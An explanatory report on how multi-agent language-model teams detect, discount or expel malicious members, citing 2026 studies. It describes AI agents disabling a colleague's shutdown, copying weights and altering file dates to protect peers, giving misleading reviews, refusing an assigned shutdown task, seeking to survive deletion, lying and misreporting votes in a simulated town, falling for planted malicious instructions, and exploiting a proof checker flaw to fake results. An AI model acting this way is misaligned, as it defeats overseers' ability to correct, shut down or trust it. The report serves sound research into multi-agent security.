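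DecentLLMs assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest. Under its scoring rule, one good answer is enough if the evaluators are reliable, so the system could tolerate a majority of bad workers. A majority of bad evaluators, however, could choose the winner.

In all four systems, an attacker could therefore do better by corrupting whatever judges the answers than by adding more ordinary members. A-Trust, credibility scoring and STAR each depend on a trusted model to judge answers, while DecentLLMs uses several evaluators.

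### Attackers that adapt

Most published tests of agent security use a fixed attack, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026). Defences usually do worse when an attacker can study their responses and adjust. Most tests also don't measure false alarms, so a defence may look good because it blocks many agents, including honest ones.

Infiltrators can also adapt to one another. *GroupGuard* (2026) describes groups of malicious agents that endorse each other's claims or jointly exclude an honest member. Such collusion is hard to detect by checking agents individually. In the STAR experiments, cooperating infiltrators adjusted their arguments to those of their allies. This lowered the unprotected teams' average success from 35.7 to 30.3 per cent, but made almost no difference with STAR (70.0 against 69.6 per cent). Although the infiltrators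 adapted to the discussion, they did not adapt to the model checking their sentences.

*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger test, in which a trained insider cut a team's debate accuracy from 69 to 25 per cent and remained effective against existing Byzantine defences. Training the honest agents to resist the insider largely removed the effect. None of these results shows how A-Trust's removal rule or STAR's checker would perform against an attacker that had learned to evade them.

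### Expelling, discounting or tolerating a member

The best response to a suspected agent depends partly on what the agent can do. A team can give less weight to a suspect's answers, but a low credibility score does not limit the orders an agent can place on its own. If an infiltrator in the purchasing team can do this, the team has to take away its permission to buy, require someone else's approval or expel it.

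Discounting is more useful than expulsion when agents contribute opinions and the evidence against them is weak, because an honest agent with a low score can still contribute and recover. However, a discounted infiltrator may still persuade others unless the system also checks or corrects its messages.

Tolerating bad members avoids false removals, but it requires several agents to do the same work. Jo and Park's example used ten workers and nine evaluators for a single question. This duplication may be worthwhile for an important decision with a clear answer, but it is less practical for a long coding project, where each agent may work on a different part and an evaluator would have to inspect every part.

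After a team expels an infiltrator, it still has to deal with the members the infiltrator misled. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) describes one defence, INFA-GUARD, that replaces malicious agents but keeps the honest agents they have influenced and repairs their output. Replacing an agent with a clean copy, as *DynaTrust* does, also makes a false removal less harmful because the team keeps a working member. Replacement is easy for a company that runs every agent itself. When agents belong to different owners, the company may have no clean copy, and the expelled agent's owner may send it back under another name.

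## Whether language models will agree on whom to remove

Most of the defences for working teams use a formula or a separate model to judge suspects. If the members vote instead, an agent that correctly suspects a colleague may still decline to vote against it, or may vote against it while the others name someone else. The calculation for the purchasing team left out both problems because it assumed that an honest agent votes to remove everyone it suspects and that each ballot concerns one named colleague. Experiments from 2026 test separately whether agents suspect a colleague, whether they are willing to vote against it, and whether they agree on whom to name.

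### Suspecting the right member

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied suspicion in a series of negotiations. Five language-model agents represent parties with a stake in a project, such as a company, a couriers' guild and an aviation safety body. They must settle five issues with four options each, which allows 1,024 deals. Each agent privately scores every deal and prefers no deal to one below its minimum score. In each round, one agent proposes a deal and the others vote. The deal passes if at least four of the five agents accept it, counting the proposer, and the negotiation fails if no deal passes within 15 rounds.

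One of the five agents secretly wants the negotiation to fail and disguises its obstruction as ordinary bargaining. One or two of the honest agents are instructed to hold out for more than their minimum. They also reject many deals, so a rejection alone does not identify the saboteur. The agents vote only on deals, and nobody leaves the group.

The same five agents meet for 20 negotiations. Between them, they carry over only a trust score from 0 to 1 for each of the others, starting at 0.5. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of setting the scores. In the beta reputation system, an agent counts each colleague's good and bad acts, such as keeping a commitment or raising a new objection after the others have met the old one. A program then calculates

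trust = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

Each negotiation that produces any evidence adds one unit of evidence, divided between good and bad in proportion to the number of good and bad acts. Older evidence loses a tenth of its weight each time. An agent that counts three good acts and one bad act in the first negotiation therefore raises its trust from 0.5 to 1.75/3, or about 0.58.

In the rubric method, the agent scores each colleague on five measures of obstruction, including how often a deal failed by one vote because that colleague rejected it. The agent chooses how to weight the measures. In the free-form method, it also chooses the criteria.

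The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In groups with two hard bargainers, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in at least 82.5 per cent of assessments by the fifth negotiation. Grok did best with the rubric and worst with free-form scoring, and Gemini did the reverse. The agents also acted on their suspicions, accepting the saboteur's proposals in 15.0 to 28.2 per cent of their votes, compared with 47.7 to 60.4 per cent for proposals from honest agents.

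But the distrusted agent was not always the saboteur. Sarker and colleagues examined votes on proposals from agents whose trust score from the voter was below 0.45. In most conditions, 69 to 100 per cent of these votes were on the saboteur's proposals. When Gemini used the rubric, only 27 to 30 per cent were, and most were on proposals from honest agents who bargained hard.

The rubric records who blocks deals but not why, so a hard bargainer who turns down a mediocre offer can look as obstructive as the saboteur. It also kept the scores Gemini gave close together, with the saboteur averaging only 0.15 below the honest agents. Gemini still ranked the saboteur last about three quarters of the time, so expelling the lowest-scored agent would usually have removed the saboteur. Expelling everyone below 0.45 might have removed mainly honest agents.

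Free-form scoring may carry a similar risk. Agents reported giving about three quarters of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise, and an honest agent that refuses to give way will score badly on the second.

### Why suspicion did not secure a deal

Every negotiation had at least seven possible deals that met all four honest agents' minimums. The honest agents could pass any of these without the saboteur, but they often failed to. The table shows how often the negotiations ended in a deal, with ranges covering the three scoring methods. The two kinds of group negotiated over different payoffs, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

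| Model and group | No trust scores | Scores only | Scores with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 47.0–53.0% | 45.0–50.5% |
| Gemini, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 43.0–48.5% | 42.5–52.5% |
| Grok, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 50.5–53.5% |
| Grok, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 35.5–45.0% | 58.0–68.5% |

Trust scores alone never raised agreement significantly. If the saboteur votes no, all four honest agents must accept, so a single hard bargainer among them can block the deal. The purchasing team has the same problem because its threshold of seven requires every honest agent to vote together.

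In groups with two hard bargainers and trust scores, about 90 per cent of Gemini's failed negotiations included a near miss, in which one hard bargainer joined the saboteur in rejecting a deal that met every honest agent's minimum. For Grok, the share was up to 48 per cent. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8 per cent of cases that its own vote was decisive. In one final round, an agent rejected a deal because it expected two others to do the same. One of them accepted, so the agent helped defeat a deal it had wrongly thought was already lost.

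Explicit instructions on how to use trust scores helped Grok. To find out why, Sarker and colleagues gave instructed Grok agents the scores that uninstructed agents had formed. In groups with one hard bargainer, this raised agreement by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, so most of the gain came from using the same information better. Instructions with random scores brought no significant gain. Gemini benefited less, and it ignored or set aside its trust scores in 74 to 94 per cent of its decisive rejections.

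With reasoning switched on, two other models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, reached a deal more than 94 per cent of the time without any trust scores, although about 15 per cent of GPT-5.4 Mini's negotiations ended in a deal below an agent's own minimum. The gap between suspicion and agreement therefore does not appear in all language models.

### Refusing to condemn a colleague

Even a mild reluctance to vote against colleagues can protect infiltrators. If honest purchasing agents withhold their votes a quarter of the time when they suspect someone, and removal takes six votes, the chance of removing a given infiltrator falls from 0.58 to 0.16. The chance of removing an innocent agent also falls, from 0.016 to 0.007.

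Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found a much stronger reluctance in spring 2026. They tested seven models in a fictional company, according to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). A "critic" model had to evaluate another model or manage the files containing that model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If the critic did the job faithfully, the other model would be shut down. The instructions did not ask the critic to prevent this.

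*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the study posted on LessWrong, describes the tasks in more detail. In one, the critic grades a financial report that shows steady losses. The company's guidelines require a C, which triggers the shutdown. In another, the critic must move only files updated in 2025 or later off a server that is about to close, and the other model's weights date from 2024. The critic is also given a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10 that summarises how well the two models have worked together.

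All seven models protected their colleagues to some extent, but in different ways:

- Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted colleague in 99.7 per cent of trials.
- Gemini 3 Pro copied a colleague's weights to another server in up to 97 per cent of trials. In one example, it changed the file's date so that the file would qualify for transfer.
- GLM-4.7 most often gave misleading reports, according to Gizmodo's *LLMs Will Protect Each Other if Threatened, Study Finds*.
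- Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task. It called the shutdown unethical and argued that its colleague deserved an appeal.

An inflated review could do more harm in a removal vote than an open refusal, because it may persuade colleagues who would otherwise have voted for removal. A group can record a refusal as an abstention.

The models protected colleagues with a good record most strongly, but they also somewhat protected those with a bad one. An infiltrator that cooperates for long enough could therefore gain defenders as well as a better trust record.

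The replication tested five of the models and confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, but not its size. The results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original researchers also got different results when they ran Gemini 3 Flash again with the same set-up. Google may have changed the model between the two runs, so the 99.7 per cent figure may describe only the version they first tested.

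The replication also replaced the threatened model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, protection for the human and the AI did not differ significantly, which makes special loyalty among AI systems a less likely explanation. The models may be reluctant to harm colleagues in general, but the experiments do not establish the cause.

Some critics think the set-up produced the behaviour. anintent's *Why AI Peer-Preservation Is the Alignment Problem Companies Are Not Ready For*, a blog post that relays criticism reported by Axios, says the models may have recognised that they were in a simulation. It quotes a reply from Yujin Potter, one of the researchers: "We never argued the model has genuine peer-preservation motivation." Inflated reviews would harm a group with an infiltrator whatever caused them. But if models behave this way only in scenarios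 that look staged, the rates will not apply to ordinary work.

The scenarios also differ from a removal vote because the critic acted alone and judged a poor performer rather than a member suspected of sabotage. A shutdown is more severe than expulsion from most teams, although a removal vote in the simulated town of Emergence World can delete an agent. Models might be more willing to take away a suspected agent's permission to place orders than to have the agent shut down.

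### Getting enough votes on one name

Honest members can fail to expel anyone even when they know who is guilty and are willing to act. Suppose all seven honest purchasing agents have identified all three infiltrators, but each may name only one person per ballot. If they choose among the three at random, at least six will name the same infiltrator only about once in 49 ballots. They could solve this by agreeing to start with the lowest-numbered suspect, or by voting yes or no on one suspect at a time.

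*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of coordination in a game called Exclusion. In every round, each agent must name one other agent to remove and send a message to two others. The group removes an agent if about two thirds of the current members name it. Everyone sees the previous round's vote count. The group wins if it shrinks to a set size before time runs out.

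No member is guilty in this game, and an agent loses nothing by being removed. Exclusion therefore shows whether agents can agree on whom to remove, but not whether they can identify a guilty member.

The groups mixed small open models from three to five families, including Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. Some groups had no information about which agent ran on which model. In others, the researchers showed each agent a true or false model name for itself and every other agent. They ran 100 games for each group size and type of label, half with families of equal size and half with families of unequal size.

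| Agents | Votes needed at the start | Removals needed to win | Round limit | Won without names | Won with false names | Won with true names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 6 or 7 | 20 | 100% | 95% | 89% |
| 12 | 8 | 9 or 10 | 20 | 83% | 58% | 50% |
| 25 | 16 | 20 or 22 | 30 | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The agents coordinated far better than chance. If nine agents voted at random, six votes would fall on the same agent in about 1 in 1,300 rounds. Groups of nine unnamed agents needed an average of 12 rounds to remove six or seven agents, so they removed an agent in about 54 per cent of rounds.

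Groups of 25 agents seem to do poorly mainly because they need so many removals to win. If groups of every size had an independent 54 per cent chance of a removal in each round, they would win about 98, 79 and 7 per cent of games, close to the 100, 83 and 8 per cent in the table. This comparison is rough, because agreement may become easier as a group shrinks, but it suggests that a group of 25 could often manage a single removal. In a separate game, groups of 25 agents without names elected a leader with three quarters of the vote 99 per cent of the time.

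### How labels divide the vote

Showing agents the model names made them split into factions. Del Giudice and colleagues grouped agents by how often one adopted another's vote after receiving a message from it, then measured how closely these groups matched the model names. The measure is near 0 when the groups and names are unrelated and 1 when they match exactly. In Exclusion, it was at most 0.08 when agents saw no names and between 0.55 and 0.76 when they saw the true names.

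False names had nearly the same effect as real ones, so the agents were following the labels rather than any similarity between models. One GPT-OSS agent, labelled as Gemma, urged others to remove an agent labelled "Gpt" because this would cut that faction from three members to two. Labels with arbitrary colours, such as teal and coral, also produced factions, with scores of up to 0.95.

These factions could protect a guilty member. In a group of nine, an expulsion takes six votes. If the group is divided into families of four, three and two, and members of the largest family never vote against one another, the other five agents cannot remove any of them, however strong the evidence. An infiltrator might gain this protection just by claiming that family's label. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents but keeping them in the records of the software that manages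 the group.

The experiment covered only small open models, and the rules gave agents very little else to base a vote on. Strong evidence against one member might lead factions to vote together, but it might not, since labels affected voting even when the agents had to elect a representative to answer a factual question. Groups with true names gave a correct answer about 10 per cent less often than groups without names.

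### Votes for advantage

Agents may also vote to remove another agent because its departure helps them. SourcePulse's *elimination_game* describes the Elimination Game as a test of social reasoning, strategy and deception. Eight language models talk in public and in private, form alliances, and vote one another out over several rounds, and then a jury picks the winner. No model has a secret guilty role, so a vote against one does not imply misconduct.

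No player in the game is guilty, so it is useful for studying what attracts votes besides wrongdoing. Alliances appear to be one factor. *A Game of Bots*, a commentary on the game's logs, describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept an alliance secret while creating a false public impression to influence another player's vote. The example shows that a player's public conduct may have little to do with how others vote, but a single case from an older model cannot show how common such deception is, or whether strong players attract more votes than weak ones.

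Even the order in which players speak can affect whom the models vote out. *Carrot-Parsnip* describes a simpler game with one hidden infiltrator, as in Werewolf. In early tests, the models tended to suspect, and eventually vote out, whichever player spoke last in the first round, because it had not said anything yet. The game had assigned the speaking order, so the silence was not evidence of guilt.

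A group could remove that cue by having all members submit their first statements at the same time, just as it could hide model names. Secret alliances are harder to prevent. Banning private messages would make them more difficult to form, but honest members could then no longer compare suspicions without alerting the suspect.

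## Emergence World: ten agents with a constitution and the power to delete a member

Emergence World is a simulated town built by the company Emergence AI. Its residents can delete one another if enough of them agree, but they don't have to, unlike the players in Exclusion and the Elimination Game, who must vote someone out. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of the town, each with ten language-model agents, that ran continuously for 15 days.

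Four of the towns each used a single model for all ten agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth town had three Gemini agents, three Grok, two Claude and two GPT-5-mini. The agents had the same names and jobs in all five towns. Mira, for example, was always the behaviour analyst and Flora the resource strategist.

The agents walk between more than 40 locations, talk, keep diaries and use over 120 tools. Their energy drains constantly, and an agent whose energy reaches zero dies. Recharging costs compute credits, the town's currency. Each agent starts with three credits and can get more through gifts, theft or grants that the other agents vote on. Some tools let agents punch each other or set buildings on fire, even though these acts are classified as crimes in the tool descriptions.

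The towns turned out very differently. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's own account.

| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Grok agents all died within about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents broke hardly any rules but neglected to keep themselves alive, and all died within a week. For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes rather than 352, and neither account explains the difference.

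### How the town deletes a resident

Each town began with a constitution of five short articles. The first lets residents amend the constitution and sets the voting rule. The others require agents to take part in public life, tie their standing to work that others can verify, hold them responsible for past acts even if they change their name, and set rules for earning credits. The constitution treats non-participation and stagnation as breaches of duty. No article specifies when the town may remove an agent or mentions violence, theft or arson, which are banned in the agents' instructions and the tool descriptions.

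A removal works like any other proposal:

1. An agent at the town hall submits a proposal.
2. The Town Hall Administrator, a language-model agent that belongs to the platform and is invisible to the residents, checks that the proposal is clear and not a duplicate.
3. The residents vote. The proposer automatically counts as a vote in favour.
4. The proposal passes once 70 per cent of the agents have voted for it, and fails once it can no longer reach that share.
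5. The administrator carries out the result. It can amend the constitution, register a new tool, create an agent or delete one, but it never does so on its own initiative.

With ten agents, a removal therefore takes seven votes, the proposer's and six others. Four refusals block it, and one of those can come from the accused. Abstaining has the same effect as refusing, because the rule measures support among all agents. With the purchasing team's error rates, a vote at this threshold would remove a given infiltrator only about one time in five.

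A deleted agent cannot register again under a new name, as it could in an open network, because creating an agent also takes a 70 per cent vote. But the scheme depends on the administrator to carry out proposals. In the mixed town, the town hall marked a proposal to create an agent called Lux as implemented, yet Lux never appeared among the residents. A removal could presumably fail in the same way, leaving an agent in the town after the record showed it had been expelled.

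The group can also remove a member without a formal vote. An agent needs credits to recharge, so if its colleagues refuse it grants and gifts, it must steal credits or die.

### Whose votes count when members die

Akkil and colleagues describe the electorate in two ways. The constitution requires 70 per cent of "all agents", while the platform description refers to the "eligible present population". The difference matters a great deal because agents in the town die.

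If "all agents" meant the original ten, a proposal needed seven votes, so the town could not pass anything after the fourth death left six agents. If "present" meant present in the town hall, four agents could meet there and delete an absent agent with three votes.

Neither reading fits what happened in the towns. In the Claude town, early proposals needed six votes besides the proposer's, or seven out of all ten residents. In the mixed town, the survivors appear to have passed further measures, including a protocol for welcoming Lux, after most of the others had died. The rule therefore probably counts every living agent, wherever it is. If so, the thresholds change as follows.

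| Living agents | Votes needed to remove one | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 4 |
| 9 | 7 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

In a group of ten agents, an accused member and one accomplice need two more agents to refuse in order to block a removal, but in a group of six they can block it alone. When only three agents are left, a removal needs all three votes, including the accused agent's, so nobody can be expelled against its will.

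Two of the mixed town's survivors, Kade and Lovely, told Lux in an open letter that a fourth member would improve the group's Byzantine fault tolerance. Four is the smallest group that can tolerate one liar when messages are unsigned. But the platform records the votes itself, so the residents did not need that protection to agree on a count. A fourth member would have made more difference to removals, because three agents could then have expelled the fourth without its consent.

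### The removal of Mira

Akkil and colleagues attribute 216 of the mixed town's 237 recorded violations to Mira and Flora, including 53 fires. According to Malwarebytes, the two had declared themselves romantic partners and grown despondent about how the town was run, and they burned down the town hall, the seaside pier and an office tower. A fire keeps everyone out of a building for four hours. If agents can vote only at the town hall, as Akkil and colleagues say, burning it also suspends voting for that time.

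The agents later deleted Mira by vote. Emergence AI writes that Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal, and quotes its diary, where Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* adds that Mira also voted to remove its partner. Mira thus behaved unlike the models that protected their colleagues from shutdown.

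Press accounts disagree about where the deletion happened. Malwarebytes places it in the Gemini town, and Verdict places it in the mixed one. Verdict must be right, at least for the runs that Emergence AI reports, because the Gemini town ended with all ten of its original residents and never gained a new one, while the mixed town lost seven. The mistake is easy to make because Mira ran on Gemini in the mixed town.

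Emergence AI doesn't give the tally, so it's unclear whether Mira's "decisive" vote was needed. A proposal passes automatically when it reaches the threshold, so Mira may have cast the vote that reached it while other supporters had yet to vote. Or the others may have been one vote short, in which case Mira could have stayed by refusing to vote for removal.

A rough calculation suggests that an offender's own vote can matter a lot under this rule. Suppose all ten agents were alive, another resident proposed the removal, and Mira and Flora both refused to support it. Six of the seven other agents would have had to agree. About 55 per cent of votes in the mixed town were in favour. If each of the seven had independently voted for removal with that probability, it would have passed about 10 per cent of the time. If Mira had voted in favour, five of the seven would have been enough, and the chance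 would have been 32 per cent. Residents may have been more willing to remove an arsonist than to approve an ordinary proposal.

The platform gave the administrator the power to delete agents before any resident thought of proposing a deletion, and it let the accused vote like everyone else. Mira chose one of the two answers on the ballot. Emergence AI nevertheless presents the case as a milestone, an agent voluntarily taking part in its own termination. Mira's diary entry gives a reason for the vote, but a language model keeping a diary in character may write a fitting reason whatever led to its vote.

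The case is also of little use for learning how to catch infiltrators, because Mira was not hiding. The theft tool's description, for instance, states that the victim and anyone nearby will know who did it. Two agents openly committed nine tenths of the town's crimes, yet removing one of them may still have required that agent's own vote.

Crime in the mixed town rose steeply until 8 April and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that crime may have reached saturation, or that the population had developed some restraint. According to Emergence AI, crime levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, which suggests a simpler explanation, that fewer agents were left to commit crimes. Mira alone had committed 43 per cent of the violations in the paper's breakdown, so deleting it would have reduced crime even if the other agents had behaved as before.

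### A vote that closes early

The Claude town had no crimes and kept all its residents. Its agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 per cent were in favour. Emergence AI calls this a rubber-stamp dynamic. Akkil and colleagues treat an approval rate above 85 per cent as a sign of pro forma approval, although they think the number of votes suggests real engagement. The agents had instructions to weigh each proposal critically and not simply vote for everything.

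The voting rule may account for part of the 98 per cent. The average proposal received 5.7 votes, just under the six it needed besides the proposer's, which suggests that voting usually stopped as soon as a proposal passed. If seven residents support a measure, three oppose it and the supporters vote first, the record contains six votes for and none against. The Claude agents may therefore have disagreed more than the 98 per cent implies.

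Closing a vote early would be a more serious problem when the vote is on removing a member. Six residents who agree with an accuser could delete another resident before it had voted or replied, and the constitution doesn't provide for a hearing or waiting period. Athenians facing ostracism had no formal defence either, but they knew the date of the vote in advance.

In the GPT-5-mini town, residents submitted proposals but nobody voted on them. Without votes, no proposal could reach the 70 per cent threshold, so the town could not wrongly remove a member, but it also could not remove a harmful one.

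### Buying votes

Agents need credits to stay alive, so an offer of credits for a vote is serious. In the Grok town, agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes and five offers to pay another agent to harm or pressure a third. Akkil and colleagues checked the offers in every town against the records of payments and votes, and found only two completed trades and no completed bribes across all five towns.

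Even those two trades were weak examples. In the Grok town, Flora and Genome voted for each other's proposals without any payment. In the mixed town, an agent received credits for a vote, then returned them and announced that "the Signal is not for sale". Bribes failed sometimes because the promised money never arrived and sometimes because the recipient gave it back.

The check by Akkil and colleagues would miss an accused agent buying votes against its own removal, which is the trade that matters most in a removal. It counts a purchase only when the seller votes for a proposal the buyer made. The accused would also have fewer votes to buy, since in a group of ten it needs only three other agents to block a removal, while the proposer needs six others to pass it.

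### Lies in a town without crime

The agents in the Claude town committed no crimes, but the researchers confirmed more lies there than in any other town. They found 18 cases in which an agent told others that it had no credits and would shut down unless they sent some, although payment records showed that it still had credits. They set aside another 11 messages from two experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how the town would react.

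These numbers overstate how often agents lied, because the same lie told to five colleagues counted five times. The 29 messages came from only about six episodes. Still, a group that judged its members by their criminal records would have found nothing against the liars. The colleagues they deceived might have been able to check their claims, because each agent's instructions showed roughly how many credits every other resident held.

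Some agents also misreported the results of votes. In the mixed town, Flora announced that a new article of the constitution was in force when the town had rejected it. Another false claim that a proposal had passed came 37 hours after the proposal was rejected. The agents could look up proposals, so they could check such claims.

### True accusations marked as lies

To find deception, Akkil and colleagues gave all 70,489 actions from the five towns to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in batches of 50. They checked what it flagged against the records of payments, votes and other actions. Outside the Claude town, the model flagged 52 messages as deceptive. Using the records, the researchers confirmed that 21 were deceptive and found that 14 were not, but they could not settle the other 17.

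Some of the classifier's 14 mistakes involved true accusations. In the Gemini town, an agent complained that Anvil had stolen five credits and committed arson. The classifier marked the complaint as fabricated, although the records show that Anvil had done both. Other mistakes involved open offers to trade votes, which may be improper but are not lies.

The classifier received only a short stretch of the town's history at a time, with at most 300 characters of detail about each action. It could not check whether the theft had happened, and an accusation may well sound like manipulation to a reader who cannot verify it.

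If a town used this classifier to choose whom to expel, it could delete the witness instead of the thief. Honest agents would also learn not to report crimes, and the group would lose much of its evidence. A judge with access to the records would have avoided the mistake about Anvil and caught the false claim, in another complaint from the same town, that an agent called Spark had stolen nothing. But it could not have resolved the 17 cases where the records didn't help.

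### How the models changed in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues also compared how each model behaved in its own town and in the mixed one. The table gives violations as a share of all actions.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

They call this "normative drift" and argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the agents around it. Emergence AI goes further and says that Claude agents "adopted coercive tactics" when they were placed with other models.

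For Claude, that conclusion rests on three acts out of 8,168, all by one agent on one day. Flora had twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent, and had twice burned the library. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade had followed the rules for nine days among frequent offenders, so it had hardly absorbed their habits. Its acts look more like private punishment of an arsonist whom the town had not removed. A trust record that only counted crimes would not show this difference, and would give Kade a worse score than an agent that had done nothing about the arson.

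Grok's rate fell much more, but Grok also played fewer roles in the mixed town. In the Grok town, it played all ten residents, and the fighting on the first day began among Blackbox, Anchor and Flora. In the mixed town, it played only Blackbox and two others, while Gemini played Anchor and Flora. Some of the drop could therefore come from the roles Grok no longer played. The model clearly matters too, since Kade's role produced violations in 3.6 per cent of actions when Grok played it in the Grok town, but 0.07 per cent when Claude played it in the mixed town.

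### Roles that call for conflict

Several agents had instructions that made trouble likely. Anchor, the conflict mediator, was told to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontation. Blackbox was told to take what it could and to trade, expose or weaponise information. Flora was told to use its resources to build loyalty or "destabilize rivals". Every agent also had to maintain its "influence". The instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do this, but then described physical violence as criminal.

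The Claude agents had the same instructions and committed no crimes, so the instructions alone don't explain the differences between towns. But the instructions make the crime rates a poor guide to how the models would behave in an ordinary workplace, where violence doesn't improve anyone's standing.

The paper also reports results from only one run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and say the general outcome was consistent while the numbers varied. They make no statistical claims about which model is better, and they used cheaper models because the flagship versions would have cost too much to run for 15 days. The only documented removal was of an agent whose guilt was obvious, so nobody can estimate how often such a town would expel an innocent member or keep a guilty one.

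### The follow-up: warnings without exclusion

In September 2026, Emergence AI released the results of Emergence World 2, in which researchers tried to deceive the agents. Techno-Science's *Diese KI-Agenten erkennen die Falle … und tappen trotzdem hinein* describes eight towns of ten agents that ran for 16 days, while Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, reports seven towns. The models were newer and, according to the Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация*, included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The all-Grok town again ended on the fourth day, after its agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy.

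The researchers hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read, planted false information, and exposed agents' private memories to others. None of the eight towns withstood all three attacks.

Some agents recognised the malicious instructions and warned their neighbours, but agents sometimes kept using the material after recognising the danger. Techno-Science and Barkley describe no town that cut off the source. Cutting it off might not have been enough, because some agents had saved the instructions in their memories. In one instance, a stored malicious address was opened again about 46 hours later. A group that expelled the sender on the first day would still have had to search its members' memories.

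The agents' language changed too. The GPT-5.5 agents dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while agents in a town with Gemini 3.5 Flash began writing wordy messages full of jargon. The researchers found some of this language hard to follow, which would make it difficult for an outsider to check why a group had voted against a member.

In every town that received false information, some agents acted on it or published it before checking, and other agents could then hear it as established fact. One planted claim was that human lawmakers were preparing to shut the agents' world down. Barkley reports that agents who believed people might end the experiment looked for ways to survive deletion.

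In another scenario, agents accepted false information from one another without checking and voted to "kill" another agent. Barkley doesn't say what that agent had done or whether the vote passed, so we can't tell whether this was a false removal. But a high threshold could fail here. Suppose one of ten agents falsely accuses another, which votes to stay. The accuser needs the votes of six of the other eight. If each of them independently believes the accusation 80 per cent of the time, the town will delete an innocent member in 80 per cent of such cases. If enough of them check the claim to lower each agent's chance of believing it to 50 per cent, the town will do so in only 14 per cent of cases. With that same chance of belief, the figure rises to 50 per cent if the eight are copies of one model that all react alike.

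## A hundred research agents that policed cheating without power to punish

Unlike the residents of Emergence World, the 100 agents in a Google DeepMind study of September 2026 could not vote to delete one another, although some of them caught others cheating and could prove it. *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, by Paglieri and colleagues, describes the events, and Clark (2026) summarises the paper in *Import AI 472*.

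All 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their task was to prove 71 mathematical statements in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. The statements ranged from simple problems to unproven conjectures. Agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read a shared library. When a submission passed the automatic checker, the system added it to the library and permanently locked the problem, so only the first agent to solve it got credit. Under the instructions, proofs had to be genuine, and any attempt to bypass the checker would earn no credit.

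According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how agents collaborate and had not planned to test for cheating.

### Twenty-seven minutes

The run began at 11:18, and by 12:15 the agents had properly solved 37 problems. An agent called prover-theta then got stuck and found a flaw in the checker. A submission could change the meaning of the statement it was supposed to prove, which made a hard conjecture trivially true. Prover-theta saved the method in its notes for future runs.

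The method then spread in large part through the library. Agents that went there to learn from good proofs found false ones, worked out how they were made and copied the method into their own notes. Some also shared it in private messages. About 27 minutes after the discovery, the group had "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

The agents' pace was a warning sign that anyone watching the run could have noticed. They took about 92 seconds per problem before the discovery and about 48 seconds afterwards, although the remaining problems were presumably the harder ones.

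### Fourteen cheats and twenty-four objectors

The researchers did not assign roles in advance. They sorted the agents into four groups by what they did during the run.

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Ignored the instruction and used the flaw |
| Converts | 5 | Held back at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to cheat, and warned others, complained, boycotted or proposed repairs |
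| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on genuine proofs until no problems were left |

Some agents fitted more than one description. Clark mentions two converts, prover-zeta and prover-iota, that cheated and also sent the organisers technical advice on fixing the checker.

Only 38 of the 100 agents knew about the flaw, and 14 of those (37 per cent) cheated. The overall rate of 14 per cent therefore understates how tempting the flaw was.

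One convert saw false proofs enter the library without consequence and concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Others lost problems to cheats while still working on genuine proofs, and decided that honest work was a waste of computing time.

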